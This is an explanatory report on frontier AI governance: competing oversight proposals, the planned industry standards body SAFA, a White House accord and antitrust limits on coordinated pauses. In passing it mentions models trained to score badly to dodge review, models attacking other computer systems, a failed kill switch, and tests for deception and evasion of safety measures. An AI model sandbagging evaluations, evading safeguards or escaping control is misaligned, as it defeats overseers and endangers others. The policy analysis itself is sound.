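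The AI industry falls furthest short on compulsory membership and a credible regulator. No American law requires frontier labs to join a safety body, and no federal agency has the power over them that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. The European Union's AI Office has only just begun enforcement. Until Congress acts, insurers could put some pressure on labs to join by charging non-members more or refusing to cover them, and large customers could do so by refusing to buy from non-members. Pressure from insurers worked in nuclear power partly because operators could hardly do without insurance, but the richest AI labs might decide to bear the risk themselves.

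## What joint standards body are the labs negotiating now, and what has delayed it?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would work more like FINRA than like Responsible Care, but no federal agency backs it yet. Demis Hassabis came up with the idea and wanted the US government to supervise the body. Much of the delay is because the government hasn't decided whether it will.

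### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. The month before, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. A regular 30-day review would take longer than Anthropic's wait, but companies could plan for it.

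Under Hassabis's plan, a standards body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a Frontier Lab. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

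A lab would voluntarily share a frontier model with the body for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, such as whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Other tests would check for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety measures. Examiners would also check that the model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read, because otherwise it is much harder to find out why the model did something.

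The labs would help design the tests at first. But a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, so Hassabis wants the body to develop its own tests that the labs cannot see, and to update the whole set perhaps every quarter.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but he gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The plan depends heavily on the requirement, which would need government backing because a private body cannot keep a company out of the market. If the danger became serious enough, the standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

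The industry would provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive computing and well-paid experts. In his essay, Hassabis puts independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. In the interview with Axios, he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. This would give outsiders a larger share of the votes on an industry-wide body than he once sought for DeepMind, whose 3-3-3 board would have had three independent members out of nine. However, the new body would not control the labs' budgets or research.

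Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmark thresholds as AI improves, which presumably means raising them. But a model that can help with a cyberattack this year will still be able to next year, when it may no longer count as frontier. A developer that stayed a few months behind the leaders might therefore never have to submit anything. The White House commitments of July 2023 had a similar flaw. The body could avoid it by tying some thresholds to a fixed level of danger.

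### A federal agency or an international forum

Amodei had set out a different plan in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He would require a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

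Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has good reason to want such protections after its dispute with the Pentagon, because an official who can block a dangerous model could also block one from a company he dislikes.

The two plans overlap in practice, though one has been compared to an aviation regulator and the other to a brokers' association. Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis would eventually make the tests compulsory. The plans differ most in the early years. Amodei's regulator could stop a dangerous model from its first day, while a lab that did badly in Hassabis's voluntary review could still release its model.

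Amodei and Hassabis also disagree about which models to cover. A lab knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so Amodei's computing threshold gives early warning, but it would miss a very capable model trained with less computing. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch that model, but only after it was trained, and a developer might train it to score badly to avoid review.

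Altman's plan covers countries as well as companies. He floated the idea at a lunch with heads of government on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and developed it in the Financial Times two weeks later. A US-led forum would set standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries that accepted the rules would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos* (2026). Their companies would need regular certification to keep that access, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026).

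| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Federal regulator, perhaps with authorised private testers | International forum led by the United States |
| What it covers | Models above benchmark thresholds | Models above a threshold of computing | Countries and companies that want advanced models |
| Main sanction | None at first, later no US release | Blocking or reversing a release | Loss of access to advanced models |

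Access to the models must have looked like a strong incentive that summer, when foreign customers had just seen Washington cut it off, but it puts less pressure on the labs that make them. Altman wrote that the forum could also oversee the labs and protect against commercial pressure to race. If the forum refused to certify OpenAI, the company might lose foreign customers but would still have its model. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce the results.

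### How a federal body became a private one

The federal version made quick progress at first. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials, and he hoped the body could be working by the end of the year. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

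The White House drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Stan (2026) writes in another summary, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that the order did not win enough support inside the administration.

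These explanations are compatible, because officials who already disliked regulation could cite two of the industry's most powerful executives. But both explanations rely on The Information's unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how much Zuckerberg and Huang mattered. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and he might have refused to sign the order whatever they thought of it.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, 李 reports. The labs had wanted a federal body partly because rivals find it hard to bind one another, and now they had to reach agreement without one. They could not expect much help from Congress either, which was moving slowly before the November elections.

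DeepMind's founders failed to get their board because Google, which owned the company, refused. In the current negotiations, the three competitors agreed on the general idea, but the government hesitated. That counts somewhat against Mallaby's inference, although the labs had not yet agreed on the difficult details.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information reported that the three labs planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the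 year or early in 2027.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit a lab, according to 李.

Turning promises into practices could be the most valuable part of this work, since researchers have struggled to tell whether labs kept many of their earlier commitments. Reporting rules would also help, because members of SAFA could expect a report within a fixed time after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

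The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Several members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to run its own tests as well. Without them, SAFA would depend on what labs and auditors told it, but testing every lab's unreleased models would require scarce experts, a lot of computing and excellent security.

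It is also unclear which companies SAFA would cover. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. The planners have not decided how companies would join.

Starting with the three founders makes some sense because they have already agreed to take part and their models are among the most capable. But it leaves Meta free to sell a new model while its rivals wait for a review. The founders would also decide when their competitors had to follow the same rules, which would make those competitors suspicious even if the founders decided fairly.

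The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and David Friedberg, an investor. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. The group had reportedly not approached everyone on the list and may have dropped some of them.

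The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He could probably help SAFA win the administration's support, but the public might want someone with fewer ties to the technology industry. Christiano would have to give up his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board to count as independent.

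The largest gap is enforcement. Stan notes that nobody has said what powers SAFA would have. Its members could agree by contract to let it fine them or publish their failures, but a lab that disliked a decision could leave and keep selling its models, whereas most FINRA members could not leave and keep selling securities.

Courts might give SAFA's standards some force. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. If SAFA had published standards by then, the state's lawyers could have compared OpenAI's conduct with them. A lab might therefore obey a standard that SAFA could not enforce. It might also push for a weak standard to make its conduct easier to defend in court.

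### Where SAFA stands in December 2026

SAFA had no confirmed launch by early December. One news aggregator reported in early October that it had formally started, but no company statement or established outlet appears to support this. The three large companies involved would very likely have announced the launch of a body meant to reassure the public. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December, lists the White House's voluntary accord among the main events since September, but not SAFA. Axios reports no new laws and no real enforcement in those eleven weeks.

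SAFA is not yet late by the timetable that The Information reported, which runs into early 2027, but it will probably miss the date Hassabis hoped for in July. Questions about membership, testing and leadership are still open. The labs may also be waiting for clearer protection under competition law, which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is reluctant to give, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

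The three companies do not always sign the same texts. In November OpenAI and Anthropic joined six governments and eight other companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security, but Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. Google may have objected only to this particular text, so its absence is weak evidence about its commitment to SAFA. Still, a body with three founders would be badly weakened if one of them disengaged.

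The Democrats' large victories in the November elections made a federal safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The labs might now hurry, hoping Congress will adopt their standards instead of writing new ones. Or they might wait, because a law could soon replace a private system that took months to negotiate.

### The White House Accord

While the labs were planning SAFA, the administration arranged a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board.

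Meta and Nvidia signed it although their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the executive order. The accord is much easier to accept. Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own directors, and no shared body gets authority over its models. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories set these dates, according to CNA:

| Date | What each company should have done |
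|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

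The accord sets dates, so it is easier to check than most of the industry's earlier promises. In January, for example, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be embarrassing. The accord's checks on what models do to other computer systems also address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The companies have only four weeks to hire the auditors, and SAFA has not decided who is qualified to do the work. A lab could meet the deadline by hiring either an experienced evaluator such as METR or a firm that has never tested a frontier model. The board committees will probably resemble the one Zico Kolter leads at OpenAI. That committee's power over the company depends on contracts and share rights that other companies don't have to copy.

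A company that missed a deadline would risk bad publicity and the White House's displeasure. Every lab has had to take that displeasure seriously since the export-control order in June, but the administration may not want to punish companies over an accord it has presented as voluntary.

SAFA and the accord could work well together if SAFA set the standards for the auditors that the accord requires. But the accord might also hurt SAFA, because an administration that already has a signed agreement with six companies has less reason to put political effort into a federal body that two of them opposed.

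### Rules written by the biggest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a few companies in it, gains control over the rules it is supposed to follow. In remarks quoted by Ya Libnan, he argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

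This objection is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models. A start-up that trains a small model to sort invoices would fall below both Amodei's computing threshold and Hassabis's benchmarks. A start-up that adapts a frontier-class open-weight model has more reason to worry, because Hassabis does not say whether an altered version would need its own review. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. They have a point, but a rule that covered all such models would impose the costs Sacks fears.

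Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently does not object to every common rule its larger rivals accept.

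SAFA has no good answer to Gomez yet, because the companies planning it are also the first it would assess. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe, while letting the labs pay for shared testing equipment. Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. The article compares a body funded by the companies it assesses to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities.

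An independent majority on the board would also help, provided the three companies did not choose all the independent members. But the labs have the most relevant experts and the most money, so a body that excluded them would take longer to start and might write worse tests. A reasonable compromise would be to let the labs advise on the tests but not vote on the thresholds.

### Open-weight developers

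Hassabis is especially worried about open-weight models. He told Axios that within 18 months they might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities, and that no government could control them. He therefore wants his rules to cover open and closed frontier models from every country. SAFA's planned first round would leave out many open-weight developers. This would spare them the cost of a review but postpone dealing with the models that worry him.

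Bringing them in would be hard. Axios points out that certification would burden them more than the large labs. Hassabis also expects labs to work with the body on weaknesses that appear after release, which is difficult for a developer that cannot recall its model.

Hassabis thinks developers will want the frontier label because it carries prestige. That seems a weak incentive, since a developer whose model does well on public benchmarks already gets plenty of attention without waiting 30 days. A law requiring developers to pass the review before selling to American companies would be a stronger incentive, though individuals could still download the model from abroad.

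### Models that never leave the lab

Hassabis's plan requires review only before release, so a lab would not have to submit a model it kept for its own use. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If these employees are right, the body would be least likely to review the most dangerous models.

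Strict tests could make this worse. A lab that expected its model to fail them could keep it inside the company and use it to help build the next one. The lab would earn less from the model, but the model could still attack other computers, as OpenAI's models did in July, or pass on its faults to its successor.

The gap is fairly easy to close in principle. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each lab sign a multiyear agreement to fund the body and give it access to the lab's models, including undeployed ones, so that the lab could not quietly withdraw either. Amodei's November plan would also cover internal use. The labs may resist opening their unreleased research to a body their rivals helped create. They might agree sooner to report incidents involving internal models, and SAFA already plans to write reporting rules.

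### A model that fails the tests

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, was disappointed that Hassabis proposed a body to find dangerous models without a plan for what to do with them. His proposal partly addresses this, because a model that failed the compulsory tests could not be sold in the United States. But the lab would still have the model, and thieves could steal it. Someone would have to decide whether the lab could keep using it or had to retrain or delete it.

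His coordinated slowdown is just as vague. He does not specify what would trigger it, how long it would last or whether a lab could refuse. A body without legal powers could probably arrange a slowdown only if all the important labs already wanted one.

By November the other labs had made more specific proposals. Amodei asked for governments to have the power to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, The Business Times reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

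Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to Asianet Newsable.

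A limit like this could stop a lab during pretraining, before it had a finished model to misuse. SAFA could check compliance by running every lab's model on the same secret text, adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. But a lab can make a model much better at hacking or research after pretraining without lowering its perplexity, so SAFA would need other tests too. Pachocki does propose using other measurements.

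A lab must also be able to stop a model that has gone wrong. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate. SAFA could require its members to test their kill switches regularly and report the results, without waiting for the labs to agree on what counts as a frontier model.

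## May competitors lawfully agree to delay or withhold a model?

An agreement among labs to hold back their next models might raise concerns under competition law. Competitors who agree to sell less, or to sell later, can look like a cartel, a group of companies that limits competition among its members. Cartels usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. The labs' concern for safety does not by itself make such an agreement lawful. A rule that every lab must test its kill switch would raise little concern.

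### Cartels and other agreements

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary contracts, so the courts have narrowed it. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons, because such agreements are nearly always harmful. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A lab would much rather be judged under the rule of reason, because it could then explain why it had agreed to delay a model.

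Felstead (2025) stresses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Anthropic decided alone in November to delay its next model, it did not violate Section 1. Nor would OpenAI if it saw the delay and independently chose to do the same. Federal authorities, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue over an unlawful agreement, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

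Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices (coordination without a formal agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission can rely on concerted practices or an exchange of information. Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A short delay for testing might qualify, but the labs would have to prove that it meets these conditions.

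A European case against carmakers shows how cooperation on safety could become unlawful. Several carmakers had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI labs could face similar penalties if they agreed on a minimum safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

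### From sharing findings to pausing together

Sharing safety findings is the least risky kind of agreement. A lab can warn its rivals that a certain trick defeats safeguards without telling them its prices or plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about Chinese competitors that try to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The main danger is that a safety report could also reveal something commercially sensitive, such as a release date.

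Adopting common tests is a little riskier, because a test can keep a competitor's product off the market. But American courts are tolerant of standards bodies, about 600 of which are private, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, the court required a manufacturer that had failed a test to show that it had been discriminated against or that the conduct was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Standards bodies lose this protection if members abuse the process. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electric cables, organised votes against plastic conduit regardless of its merits.

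The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies some extra legal protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part in it. To qualify, a standards body must be open, balance the interests involved and offer a way to appeal. SAFA, the labs' planned standards body, might therefore have difficulty qualifying if its founders wrote tests for competitors that had no say in them.

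Refusing to deal with a lab that fails the tests is riskier still, because the refusal is aimed at a particular company. Hovenkamp thinks members of a standards body may agree not to deploy or use a product it has identified as unsafe, but the Supreme Court was much more suspicious in the 1960s. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a trade association that included its competitors had arbitrarily refused to approve its gas heater, and that gas companies then would not supply gas for it. The Court allowed the case to proceed. A lab that failed a test its rivals had helped to write could make a similar complaint if the big cloud companies jointly refused to rent it computing power. The lab would have a weaker case if the body published the result and each cloud company decided for itself whether to do business with the lab.

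A joint pause carries the most risk because the labs would be agreeing to restrict output, which courts normally condemn outright. Hovenkamp argues that a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to work because profit-seeking competitors cannot be trusted to choose the best amount of innovation for everyone else. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers even the rule of reason a fragile basis for such a deal, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

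### The engineers' defence

The labs would reply that they had paused to prevent a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price for a project. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

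The Court did not deny that badly designed buildings could kill people. It held that judges must ask how a restraint affects competition, and may not decide that competition is bad for an industry. Engineers who thought competition was harmful in theirs could ask Congress for an exception. An AI lab that told a judge competition had become too dangerous would be making the engineers' argument about a much larger disaster.

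Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not the labs' customers. But this argument works only if a court will count harm to outsiders. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects that counting such harm would invite judges to excuse anticompetitive agreements for many other social goals.

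David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offers a better defence. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that companies need to carry out a legitimate joint project. If several labs were testing one another's models for dangerous abilities, for example, they might agree to delay releasing those models so that the tests could be finished first. A general promise to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to link to such a project.

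John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the labs have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. They could have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated later releases as a consequence. A judge would look at what the labs had agreed, so different wording alone would not make a cartel lawful. But an agreement designed around testing from the start would be easier to defend.

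### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a detailed plan for a joint halt. Under the plan, as Felstead summarises it, frontier labs test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other labs learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models, and none of them publishes related research. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

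Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

| Version | What the labs promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission tests, report failures to one another and pause | High, since a court may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still considerable |
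| Pausing requirement | To obey a law that requires the pause | None |

An independent expert auditor applying fixed tests helps because it has less reason to protect the labs' profits. But one lab's failure would still stop its competitors from selling, and American courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with a common partner as a single conspiracy. Using an auditor would be easier to defend if the labs had no influence over the test thresholds.

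Features such as firm promises, mutual checks and penalties for cheating make a pause more reliable, but they also increase the legal risk. Felstead points out that they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In the earlier example of two labs in an assurance game, a lab can encourage restraint by promising to pause if its rival does, but a lawyer might advise against making that promise because the rival's acceptance could create an agreement.

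OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. Assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output. The charter leaves the details to later negotiations, so the problem may never arise.

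### What the authorities said in late 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not believe they needed a waiver. The discussions appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Even if OpenAI is right that those discussions need no waiver, it could still need legal protection before promising Anthropic that it would delay a model.

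Two days later Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

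The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was less welcoming than Woodward. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big labs wanted to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden and thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already permits it. His view supports sharing and testing, but it does little for labs that want to agree on pace. An updated version of the 2014 guidance might not help them either, because the original concerned technical threats, not release dates.

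The agencies also left a gap in their general guidance when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour tells companies in advance which conduct the authorities will not challenge. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted about AI opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance.

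Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal became part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would protect warnings between labs but not a promise to delay a model. Legal 500 notes that the White House Accord gives its signatories no immunity either, although the administration brought these competitors together.

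### Two lawsuits

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that Amodei's essay proposed an unlawful agreement and that the other leaders publicly accepted it the same day. They argue that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

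The plaintiffs will have to show that the statements amounted to an agreement. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", commits SpaceXAI to very little, and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. This suggests that the leaders were expressing support without binding their companies, though private messages could show otherwise. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural and does not settle whether a joint slowdown is legal.

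The same month, four nonprofits sued the labs for the opposite reason. They want a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order could impose a pause without an agreement between competitors. But it would be an extraordinary remedy, and the nonprofits would first have to persuade a judge that California's unfair competition law allows it.

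### Barrier, cost or excuse

Competition law is mostly a burden on sharing findings and adopting tests, and official clearance could reduce it. The burden exists even if the labs would win in court. A researcher who finds a weakness in a rival's model may need a lawyer's permission to report it, and Just Security describes how a long legal review can discourage busy researchers from asking. Clear guidance would help them, as would a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

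Antitrust law can also be a convenient excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hold back tests on unreleased models. But the labs would have had good commercial reasons to hide those models from each other anyway. Days after their leaders had stressed the issue, none of the labs had asked Woodward for a meeting. This also counts somewhat against them, although they may have needed more time.

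Antitrust law is a real barrier to a joint pause, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would remove only part of it, because the letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so labs that sell in Europe would still have to consider Article 101.

Even so, the likely damages might be bearable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint delay cost 50 million subscribers $5 each. Damages of three times their loss would be $750 million, or about four days of the payments Anthropic has committed to make over the coming year. Business customers might claim much more, and the labs would also face years of litigation and, in principle, criminal charges. But a lab that believed a pause would prevent a catastrophe could rationally accept a lawsuit of this size. If it refused to pause, the larger reason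 would probably be fear of losing ground to its rivals rather than fear of legal liability.

A law requiring the pause would solve the antitrust problem most completely, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable and imminent danger, great enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could then stop a particular dangerous model, but the labs would not get the general slowdown Amodei wants. For that, they would need a broader law or would have to keep deciding separately.

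## How could labs in several countries agree and check on one another?

Congress could pass a law making every lab in the United States pause at the same time, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could carry on in China. An agreement that covered them would need Beijing's consent as well as theirs, and each side would want to know whether the other was keeping it.

### What borders add

If Anthropic broke a contract with OpenAI, OpenAI could sue in an American court. An American judgment against DeepSeek would have much less effect unless a Chinese court enforced it. Governments can make promises on their companies' behalf in a treaty, but international courts can usually hear a dispute between states only if both consent. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let foreign judges rule on a technology it considers vital.

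Governments also care which companies win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American allies want strong companies of their own, especially since June, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. Canada has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News, which gives the government a reason not to slow the company down.

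Military use makes inspection harder. An army can use the same model that a lab sells to businesses, and train its own models on the same kind of chip that labs use. A foreign inspector checking that a data centre was not training a banned model might therefore learn what the armed forces were doing there, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would easily accept that.

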